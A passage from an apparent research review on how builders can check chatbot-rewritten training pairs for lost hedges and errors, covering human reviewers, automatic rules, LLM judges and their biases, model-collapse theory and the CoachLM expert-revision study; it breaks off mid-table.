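Part of this gap comes from how the two groups worked. Up to six people highlighted each answer, and six people agree unanimously less often than four. Correcting an answer also removes text that is not false. In one case, the chatbot named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as director David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the top prize at Cannes. The participant put in the right film and deleted the sentence about the prize, although *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win it. The researchers counted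 that whole sentence as hallucinated.

Still, asking reviewers to repair an answer instead of just approving or flagging it probably makes them read more closely, but they can miss errors. One of the four participants left a wrong film title in an answer about another director's work. The people who built the dataset had also chosen answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when most answers are fine.

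### Small errors and confident wording

People are much better at noticing large errors than small ones. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 people in the United States nine questions each from a test of common misconceptions. Each question came with an answer that was true, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Some participants saw only the question and answer, some also saw three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves.

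| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

*Average rating for accuracy, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).*

Without search results, people rated slightly wrong answers only 0.32 points below true ones and gave even badly wrong answers a middling score. Search results about doubled the gap between true and slightly wrong answers. People still rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale, even though the search results included the correct answer in about nine cases out of ten. These ratings are averages, so they don't show what share of errors people missed.

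Participants were least confident when they rated the slightly wrong answers, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem they could not identify. A builder could therefore let reviewers mark a pair "not sure" and send those pairs to someone who knows the subject, though Nahar and colleagues did not test that.

Confident wording makes errors harder to see. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes telling them to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers (people paid per task through an online platform) then marked the errors. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

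The crowdworkers under-reported factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers also under-reported what Hosking and colleagues call inconsistency, where a text misrepresents the material in the request, even though they could have caught these errors by comparing the two texts in front of them. Again, they missed more when the text was assertive.

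When a rewriter deletes a hedge, it introduces an error and also makes the sentence sound more trustworthy, so even reviewers who are looking for errors may miss it, as Yue and colleagues did when "likely" became "will".

How well reviewers find errors also depends on what the builder asks them. In Hosking's experiment, factual errors and inconsistencies lowered an answer's overall quality score far less than a refusal to answer did. A builder who asks only whether a rewrite is good, or better than the original, will therefore miss many changes of meaning. Asking about each kind of error separately is better, but reviewers' general impressions still affect their judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed reviewers an answer that belonged to a different request, the reviewers marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts had not changed.

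Many people expect an error to look like bad writing. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. One participant who had not knowingly encountered any described a use that seemed safe, having a chatbot shorten or rearrange their own text. Polishing question-answer pairs is much the same task.

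Readers who miss an error don't seem to register it unconsciously. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports the brain activity of 27 people as they read. Hallucinated words produced a different response from other words only when the reader recognized the hallucination. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible text weakens the brain's detection of conflicts. However, each person saw few hallucinated words, and readers who lacked the relevant knowledge would have had no conflict to detect.

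*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) claims that participants could not detect hallucinations at all. It bases this on the lack of a significant link between the hallucinations participants perceived and those actually present, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with participants detecting them quite well.

### Following a suggestion that is usually right

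Reviewers also tend to accept what a system proposes, particularly if it has been right before. This is called automation bias, and the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

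Wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, though the most experienced were affected least. The share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

A polishing run unintentionally builds the same kind of trust, because the first few dozen rewrites a reviewer reads will probably be fine. But rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement, with nothing to look up, while the IBM employees had a document to check against and rejected most wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research which found that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

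If so, reviewers will be better at judging whether a rewrite is faithful than whether an answer is correct, because they can compare the rewrite with the original. A reviewer who has to decide whether a Pi 5 needs a 5-ampere supply, and doesn't know, is in a situation more like the radiologists'.

The same paper cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice from an AI system made them less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that explanations from the system do not reliably help and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. A builder might ask the rewriter to list and justify its changes, which could save the reviewer time, but a confident note such as "clarified the cause" might also reassure the reviewer into checking less carefully.

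A randomized trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* had more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. The researchers say that doctors working with the model usually identified its hallucinations and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure counts only hallucinations that cardiologists noticed, so it can't show how many they all missed, as an experiment with planted errors could.

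### Which ways of reviewing have evidence behind them

Builders have to choose who reviews the pairs and what the reviewers see. Researchers have tested only some of these choices.

| Choice | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original alongside, or rewrite alone | Search results beside an answer (Nahar and colleagues) | Better at telling true from false |
| Changes marked, or a clean copy | Related passages highlighted (Ashktorab and colleagues) | No clear benefit |
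| Own answer first, or suggestion first | Formulate prompt (Ashktorab and colleagues) | No clear benefit |
| Repairing errors, or only marking them | Correcting against highlighting (Liu and colleagues) | More agreement, more text marked |
| Subject expert, or general reader | Radiologists by experience (Dratsch and colleagues) | Experts misled less often |
| One reviewer, or two | None | |

Giving reviewers the original is the easiest choice to defend, even without a direct test. A reviewer who sees only the polished answer cannot know that the original mentioned the cable or included the word "probably". Hosking's results suggest that having both texts is not enough, because reviewers may read the polished one and only glance at the other. It seems sensible to have them read the original pair first, so that they form their own idea of its meaning before the polished version can influence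 them.

Marking the changes, as a word processor does, would make a deleted "probably" visible. Liu and colleagues used tracked changes, but only to record what people did, so nobody knows how much the marks help a reviewer. They are likely to help most when the rewriter changed little. If it replaced nearly every word of a forum reply, the important change will not stand out. Marks also draw attention away from unchanged text, where errors from the original remain.

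The evidence for experts is better, although the medical studies compare levels of experience within a profession rather than specialists with the general public. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which those with more training had about 91% lower odds of being swayed by a model's estimate of cancer risk. The researchers caution that this needs confirming in a larger group. Hosking's comparison of crowdworkers with experts is less informative than it looks, because the experts were the researchers themselves and their answers defined what counted as an error.

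Reviewers need expertise most when judging whether an answer is correct. Checking that a rewrite is faithful to the original, such as noticing that it dropped "might be the cable", takes care more than knowledge. A careful general reader could therefore check pairs for faithfulness and pass the technical claims to a specialist. This approach is reasonable but untested.

A second reviewer will catch some errors the first misses if they work separately and miss different things. Reviewers seem to differ, since the annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues found changes of meaning at very different rates. But two reviewers who are both reassured by confident wording will tend to miss the same errors, so the second will help less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest.

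Tiredness probably reduces detection too. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged whether news texts were genuine. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". However, the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, so very few can have reached 30 texts. The tired readers also became too suspicious, whereas a tired reviewer of mostly good rewrites might well approve everything. The result supports keeping review sessions short, but not any exact limit.

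Since detection varies so much between tasks, a builder should measure it. One way is to deliberately damage some faithful rewrites and mix them into the pairs for review. The damage should resemble the errors rewriters make, such as a missing hedge, a changed number, an extra claim or a question that no longer fits its answer. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between about 60% and 86%. The builder must remove the damaged pairs after the review, before training.

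Obvious errors are no use for testing how well reviewers find errors in fluent answers. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong request as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated them lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers were clearly paying attention, but they still under-reported factual errors.

### Reviewers who use a chatbot themselves

A builder who pays for human review may get a chatbot's review instead. In September 2026, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The work included evaluation tasks, and internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*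 (2026).

Estimates of how often workers use chatbots come mainly from studies of people paid to write text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform used a chatbot to summarize research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), which reported a later experiment, estimated about 30% for a similar task. Asking people not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, such as by blocking copying and pasting, roughly halved that share.

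The platform now seems to matter most. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and looked for signs of chatbot use, mainly copying the questions and pasting in text from elsewhere (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Making chatbots harder to use did not necessarily make people work carefully.

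Speed is a poor way to tell whether someone used a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of the 44 listed unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot users if anything took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six.

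Reviewing is harder to monitor than writing, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" leaves no text to examine. Even when people do write, click records can miss their use of a model's suggestions. In the IBM experiment, the researchers judged that participants had used the model's suggestion in 142 tasks, but participants had not pressed the copy button in 45 of them.

Some chatbot use by reviewers is acceptable. Liu and colleagues gave half of their participants GPT-4o for looking up facts and found no sign that it made them less thorough. It becomes a problem when a reviewer pastes in both versions and asks whether the meaning is the same, especially if the same chatbot did the rewriting. The builder then pays a person's wages for a machine check, and may believe that the pairs have had two independent checks when they have had one. Builders can plant errors to catch a reviewer who approves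 everything, but this won't catch one whose chatbot is good at finding those errors. Builders therefore also need to ask reviewers how they work, and make it safe for them to answer honestly.

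## What automatic checks can take over

A program can compare every rewritten pair with its original and apply the same test each time. The simplest programs catch only obvious failures. The most demanding ones use another language model to judge meaning or truth, but that model has weaknesses too, and it may share some of them with the chatbot that did the rewriting.

### Rules that catch failed rewrites

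*Reformatted Alignment* used rules that kept the original answer whenever a rewrite had obviously gone wrong. One rule rejected any rewrite less than half as long as the original, because ChatGPT sometimes returned only the sentences it had changed. For requests about code, another rule rejected the rewrite if only one version contained code. For exam questions, the rewrite had to contain the known answer.

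A rule can also check a conclusion if the rewriter has to state it in a fixed form. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to check their own solutions to mathematics problems. For the training data, GPT-4o polished written checks of solutions and ended each with one of three set sentences, saying that the answer was correct, incorrect or could not be verified. The researchers knew the true results, so they could discard every check that ended with the wrong verdict. This filter doesn't catch bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict, and most forum answers have no known result to compare with.

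Other rules measure how much the wording changed. In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewrote texts before giving them to a language model to translate or summarize, and used the original if the two versions differed too much. One of their measures was edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the original. Two invented rewrites of "It is probably undervoltage, so get the 3A supply" show the weakness of this measure.

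| Rewrite | Words edited | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "It is undervoltage, so get the 3A supply." | 1 | 0.11 |
| "Undervoltage is the likely cause; a 3-ampere supply is advisable." | 9 | 1.00 |

A similarity threshold that separates these two rewrites will keep the one that lost the hedge and reject the faithful one. Similarity is still useful when the builder asked only for grammar corrections, because a large change then means the chatbot did more than it was told. When the builder asked for a formal tone, a large change is expected.

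Rules aimed at a single fault work better. A program can flag any pair in which a number appears in one version but not the other, which would catch a refund period that changed from 14 days to 30. It can also flag pairs in which the original contains a listed hedge and the rewrite contains none, though the list needs to include spellings like "prob". It can count how many answers in the whole dataset open with the same words. These rules take almost no computing power, and a reviewer can immediately see why the program flagged a pair.

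### Comparing the claims in both versions

To compare meaning, a program can list the claims in each version and test whether the other version supports them. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a language-model judge that does the first half of this and calculates

faithfulness = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

HalluScan's judge may use general knowledge as well as the supplied text. When checking a rewritten pair, it should use only the original, or it will accept true additions that the original did not contain. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer that lost half its content can still score 100%. A second comparison should check whether the original's content still appears in the rewrite.

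Suppose a chatbot rewrites "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply, might be the cable tho" as "Undervoltage is the cause. Use a 3-ampere supply, which can power any external drive."

| Claim | Found in | Does the other version support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undervoltage is the cause | Rewrite | No, the original only makes it probable |
| Use a 3-ampere supply | Rewrite | Yes |
| This supply can power any external drive | Rewrite | No |
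| Undervoltage is probably the cause | Original | Yes |
| Get a 3-ampere supply | Original | Yes |
| The cable might be the cause | Original | No |

The first comparison finds the invented promise and the lost hedge, and the second finds the missing cable. The second comparison misses the lost hedge because the rewrite's firm claim supports the original's hedged one. If the rewriter had softened a firm claim instead, only the second comparison would have shown it.

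The method can fail while the program is listing claims, before it compares them. If it lists the original's first claim as "undervoltage is the cause", it has dropped the hedge, and the two versions seem to agree. The prompt must therefore specify that hedges are part of the claim. It also makes sense to add a separate question about certainty, since the model that Belem and colleagues used to compare the certainty of two texts followed the average human rating fairly well.

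The program should compare the questions in the same way as the answers. It will still miss errors that appear in both the original and the rewrite, such as advice to use a 3-ampere supply for a Pi 5.

Either a general chatbot or a smaller model trained only for the task can judge whether one text supports another. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for the smaller model, saying that chatbots are expensive, may hallucinate while judging and may give different verdicts on the same text. Its system judges each claim separately, which would show a reviewer where to look. But the available test data labelled only whole responses, so the accuracy of the individual verdicts is unknown.

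### Ranking pairs by how improbable they are

Some methods look for faulty pairs without using the originals. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on fine-tuning data with known errors. All four use the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in each answer as it trains on the dataset, on the theory that an answer that stays improbable may be wrong. The best method averaged these probabilities over all the tokens in the answer and all the passes through the data.

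| Source of the faulty pairs | Random ranking | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | 50.0 | 84.3 |
| Corrected during another dataset's peer review | 34.9 | 48.1 |
| Found in Alpaca | 45.1 | 55.4 |

*Average precision in per cent. A score of 100 means that every faulty pair ranked above every sound one.*

The high score came from planted errors, which included empty answers and answers that belonged to other questions. Natural errors, such as an Alpaca answer that gave the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8, were much harder to find. These scores are slightly inflated, because they come from whichever of four model sizes worked best on each dataset. Weber-Genzel and colleagues left hallucinations out of their list of errors.

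The method may do even worse on polished pairs. Ren and colleagues found that models give chatbot-written answers a higher probability than human ones, so polishing probably makes false answers harder to detect this way. Probability can also be a poor guide to truth when style plays no part. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 candidate solutions from a small model for each matrix in a matrix problem. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices, but the model's most probable candidate was that accurate for only 19.2%. Ranking pairs by probability can bring empty or mismatched answers to the top of a reviewer's list, but a place near the bottom doesn't show that a pair is correct.

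### Language models as judges

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested how well eight models could judge whether a cited web page supports a claim, a task close to checking faithfulness. They took a report with 624 claims, each citing a web page, and deliberately introduced errors into many of them. For example, one altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook described it as infinite.

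The eight judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of passed claims that were supported with the share of supported claims that the judge passed. A judge would score 0.75 if a quarter of the claims it passed were unsupported and it rejected a quarter of the supported ones. The differences between judges could be due to chance, so the expensive models had no clear advantage over the cheap ones. The task was harder than comparing two short answers, though, because a web page contains far more text than a forum reply and only 18% of the claims were supported.

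Detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms. In *C2-Faith* (2026), judges looked for faults that researchers had planted in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, 94.7%, but it also flagged 29.6% of the sound examples. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 rewritten pairs with 500 faulty ones, it would catch about 474 faulty pairs and flag about 2,800 sound ones, so roughly six flags in seven would be false alarms. The judges were also worse at locating faults than at detecting them. They identified the exact step in only 56–68% of cases, so a reviewer can't check only the sentence a judge flags.

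A builder can measure both rates in advance by giving the judge a mix of faithful and deliberately damaged rewrites, as with a human reviewer.

### Judges that favour familiar writing

Models tend to rate their own writing too highly, which is a drawback of the convenient option of having the rewriter check its own work, as in VerIH. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly, so it seems to come more from style or reasoning habits than from a preference for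 a particular model's name.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment can't yet show whether a model judged its own answers more or less accurately than its rivals did. It does show that the choice of judge changes the result. It also gives a reason not to ask a judge which version is better, because doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the rankings. A rewrite that adds unsupported explanation could therefore rank above a faithful one.

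Judges also prefer answers written by models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models and never showed a judge its own answers. Each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others. This preference was closely linked to familiar wording, and it shrank by 61% when the statistical analysis controlled for the probability each judge assigned to the text.

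The order of the two answers affected the judge's choice more than the model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the answers, the judge chose a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons. A builder who uses a judge to compare two versions should therefore run the comparison in both orders and send the pair to a person if the verdicts conflict.

Not every study finds that judges prefer models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern. Neither did *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) after subtracting human scores to remove any real difference in quality. The size of the effect appears to depend on the models and the task. Work by Pombal and colleagues,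 cited by Ansari and colleagues, suggests that asking for a yes or no on specific points instead of an overall preference may reduce the effect but does not remove it.

Using a judge from another model family removes only part of the problem, because models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Agreement was highest between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which supports using a judge from a different family. But agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

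Judges of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with a cheaper alternative called decision models. The maker of one decision model warns that the model may read negation and scope (how far a statement applies) too literally. LLM judges instructed to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. A small change of wording can alter a claim's scope or negation, so two judges that agree about a polished answer may both have missed a word like "only".

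### How good an imperfect checker has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out mathematically when an imperfect checker is good enough. They studied model collapse, the decline in performance that can follow when models train on text or labels that other models produced. In their simplified case, each example has one of two labels, a model has assigned some labels wrongly, and a checker decides which examples to keep.

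Let *p* be the share of wrong labels, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right one and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After checking, the right labels make up (1 − *p*)φ of the original data and the wrong ones *p*ψ. Training succeeds if the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, which happens when

*p* < *p*\* = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

With no checker, ψ equals φ and the threshold *p*\* is one half. A perfect checker keeps no wrong labels, which raises the threshold to one. With unlimited data, the trained model is always right below the threshold and always wrong above it.

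The same quantities give the residual error rate after checking. In the following invented cases, 5% of the rewritten pairs are faulty.

| Checker | Sound pairs kept | Faulty pairs kept | Threshold | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Makes different mistakes from the rewriter | 90% | 30% | 75% | 1.7% |
| Makes mostly the same mistakes | 90% | 80% | 53% | 4.5% |

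All three thresholds are far above 5%, so the theorem would predict a perfect model even without checking. But it assumes that there are only two possible labels, that a simple rule connects them to the examples, and that the supply of examples is unlimited, so correct examples can outweigh wrong ones. If a refund period appears in only one pair and is wrong there, no correct examples offset the error. For facts of that kind, the residual error rate is the more useful figure.

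The theorem also assumes that the checker decides on each example independently of the others. It allows the checker's mistakes to resemble the generator's, but the benefit can then disappear. A checker identical to the model that produced the labels would agree with all of them, so φ and ψ would both be one and the threshold would return to one half, as if nobody had checked. The last row of the table comes close to this. If two checkers each kept 30% of the faulty pairs, 9% would pass both if their errors were independent, but 30% would if they missed the same faults.

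Even quite a poor checker can help. In the matrix experiment, Feng and colleagues let a controlled share of wrong solutions through. With 10 million examples, the newly trained model outperformed the one that had produced the solutions once the checker blocked about half of the wrong ones.

In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept those to which a model assigned the highest probability. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries itself, worked no better than selecting at random, while selecting with Llama-2 produced a model that outperformed the original. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 did well because it chose examples that were easy to learn from. The result is evidence against assuming that a stronger model is a better checker, but it is not clear support for self-checking either, because neither model had to judge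 whether the summaries were faithful. The final score measured word overlap with human summaries, so it would hardly change if a summary lost a hedge.

Later work casts doubt on the sharp threshold. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that estimates numbers instead of choosing between two labels, with a checker that accepts data close to its existing estimate. The results improved or worsened gradually with the quality of the checker. Filtering makes the model's estimates less scattered but pulls them towards the checker's bias, so one round of training helps if the reduction in scatter outweighs the added bias.

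When each model produces the training data for the next, the models converge over many rounds on what the checker treats as correct, even where the checker is wrong. More data does not prevent this. Polishing a dataset once carries little risk of such collapse, because it is a single round and starts from human text. The risk grows if a company uses each trained model to rewrite the data for its successor and has the same judge approve every version. If that judge treats "probably" as padding, each generation is likely to sound more certain than the last.

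### Whether machines now check better than people

There is a good case that machines are now better checkers than people, who miss many errors in confident prose and rarely have time to read everything. When a model and a human label disagree, the model is often right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in news summaries that experts had already labelled. Two people then reviewed cases where the three verdicts differed. When both models disagreed with the experts' label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. Both models were small and cheap and ran with as little reasoning as possible, so today's best models would probably do better.

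The main weakness of this evidence is that the reviewers saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, and the original labels had no explanation attached. The reviewers were also two of the paper's authors and had no special training in the task.

The result also depends on the two models agreeing. When GPT-5 Mini disagreed with both Gemini and the experts, the reviewers upheld it in only 4 of 22 cases. In 19 of those cases, it had passed a summary that Gemini and the experts considered faulty, and the reviewers agreed with it only once. When Gemini was the one that disagreed, the reviewers upheld it about three quarters of the time, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

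Disagreement between models is also a sign that a case is difficult. Leung and colleagues used six models to help label their data, and a person decided the cases where the models disagreed. When the question was whether a source supported a claim, each model matched the person's decision in only 43–67% of those cases.

Atasoy and colleagues did not review the summaries on which both models and the experts agreed, so any error they all missed stayed in the data. The same would happen in a polishing project that sent only flagged pairs to a person. Machines can reasonably do the first reading of every pair, with people deciding the cases where two different judges disagree. But a person also needs to read a random sample of the pairs that passed every check, because faults that the rewriter and the judges all miss can only be found in that sample.

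## What human revision adds, what it costs and how many pairs to check

A builder can have people read every rewritten pair, a random sample, or only the pairs most likely to be faulty. The choice depends on how much the trained model improves when people correct its data, how long the work takes and how much a sample can show about the rest of the pairs. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives unusually full figures for the improvement and the time, from a project at the Chinese technology company Huawei.

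### What 17 language experts changed

The Huawei researchers drew 6,000 pairs at random from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 generated. They gave these pairs to 17 professional language experts, such as translators and editors, who had 11 years of experience on average.

The experts first set aside 1,088 pairs as unsuitable. In 41.7% of these, the question depended on something missing, such as an article that appeared only as "[Link to an article]". Another 27.7% required knowledge the experts didn't have, such as which chords belong to an E minor scale. These last 300 or so pairs made up 5% of the sample, even though the dataset contains mostly general questions. In a dataset about medicine or electronics, general editors would have to set aside far more.

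The experts revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,900 or so pairs, or 46.8%. They had to bring every pair up to at least 95 points on a 100-point scale. Correctness and relevance could earn at most 80 points, and the rest came from things like rich detail and a warm, engaging tone. The experts therefore had to revise a plain answer even if it was right, so the 46.8% is not an error rate.

| Main change to the answer | Share of revised answers |
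|---|---|
| Added detail, explanation or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewrote unnatural, irrelevant or illogical text | 24.5% |
| Changed the layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Corrected facts or calculations | 6.7% |
| Other | 1.9% |

Factual corrections were the main change in about 154 answers, roughly 3% of those the experts considered for revision. Experts probably corrected facts in more answers than that, because each answer was counted only under its main change, and an expert who expanded an answer may also have corrected a date in it. Still, most of the effort went into changes that a chatbot can make. A builder who has already used a chatbot to polish the data should ask reviewers to ignore style and check only for changed meaning and false statements.

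### What the revisions did for the trained model

The researchers put the revised pairs back into Alpaca, trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on the whole set, and compared it with the same model trained on the original Alpaca. PandaLM, a model built to judge answers, compared each model's answers with reference answers on four sets of test requests. Changing 4.4% of the pairs raised the win rate by an average of 8.4% in relative terms, or about 4.6 percentage points.

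They then trained a small model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts, using the about 700 pairs that the experts had changed most. CoachLM rewrote almost all of Alpaca, and a LLaMA model trained on the result improved by an average of 29.9%, or about 18 points.

| Test requests | Original Alpaca | Experts' revisions merged in | Rewritten by CoachLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoachLM150 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
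| PandaLM170 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna80 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| Self-Instruct252 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

*Win rate against reference answers in per cent, counting a tie as half a win.*

These results seem to favour paying for a little expert revision and leaving the rest to a machine, but answer length may partly explain them. CoachLM also lengthened the average answer from 44 words to 143, and LLM judges often reward length. People who compared the models' answers without knowing their source also preferred the new ones, by 64.3 points to 58.6 out of 100, but they used the scale that gives points for detail and warmth.

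A chatbot's ratings of training data can differ widely from a person's. The share of pairs that ChatGPT rated above 4.5 out of 5 rose from 17.7% before rewriting to 78.9% after. When three of Huawei's experts scored a random 150 answers before and after rewriting, the average rose only from 71.2 to 75.0 out of 100. One expert described a case in which CoachLM expanded on a hallucination in the original answer as if it were fact. None of these scores measures factual accuracy separately, so the project can't show whether CoachLM's data contained more or fewer false statements than the original.

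The comparison also puts the experts at a disadvantage, because they revised only 2,301 pairs while CoachLM rewrote nearly the whole dataset. The win rate rose steadily as more of the experts' revisions replaced original pairs. Extrapolating from this trend, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 7,300 human revisions would match CoachLM, which assumes that the trend continues to three times the largest number they tested. That many revisions would take some 400 person-days at the experts' pace.

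### Training on checked and unchecked answers

CoachLM's experts added so much detail that we can't separate out the effect of correcting errors. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating it. The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer 534 questions about a Samsung television, giving it the relevant part of the manual each time. One of them then corrected the answers by hand, and two chatbots each corrected another copy. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version and measured the share of claims in its new answers that the manual supported.

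| Training answers | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90.8% |
| Uncorrected | 88.0% |
| Corrected by a person | 88.1% |
| Corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% |
| Corrected by Llama 3 70B | 82.0% |

Correcting the answers by hand made almost no difference. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap between the person and GPT-4o could easily be chance. Human judges found hallucinations about equally often with both (14 and 13 answers in 100). Correction by the weaker chatbot apparently did harm.

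Changing what the data covered helped more. Lewis and colleagues took another dataset, generated by Llama 3, and added 100 examples in which the right reply was that the manual didn't contain the answer. The share of answers that the judges considered good rose from 82% to 91%. A reviewer who checks pairs one at a time for errors wouldn't notice that such examples were missing.

The result may not apply to a model that answers from memory. The television model had the manual in front of it for every question, so it didn't need to learn correct facts in training. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes a model that had no such document. Hosen trained Mistral-7B on 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Every conversation passed the automatic checks, which tested its structure but not whether its content was true.

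On questions about healthcare, admissions and scholarships, the fine-tuned Mistral made four confident factual errors, while the original made none. All four errors were already in the training answers. Hosen then checked 40 random training answers against outside sources and found factual errors in 11. A language model comparing the two versions preferred the original on 46% of the test questions and the fine-tuned one on 18%. Hosen didn't train a third version on corrected answers, so the project doesn't show how much of the damage a review would have prevented.

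*khammoon* (2026), a project on splitting Thai words into their smallest meaningful parts, suggests that the order of training matters. A model trained on a chatbot's uncorrected labels had an F1 score of 0.977, which rose to 0.992 after one round of label corrections and 0.996 after a second. With a final stage of training on labels made by people, the model reached 0.997 whichever version of the chatbot's labels it had started from. A builder could train on the whole rewritten set first and finish with a few hundred pairs that people have checked closely. Nobody seems to have tested this with rewritten answers, and *khammoon* warns that the last stage can make a model forget patterns that the human data lacks.

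### When the human share nears zero

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how much human data a dataset needs. They took eight datasets mostly written by people, four for answering questions about a text and four for judging whether a text supports a claim. For each human example, they had GPT-3.5 generate a new one from the same text. They then replaced human examples with generated ones in steps, keeping the total constant, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture.

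| Question-answering dataset | All human | 90% generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
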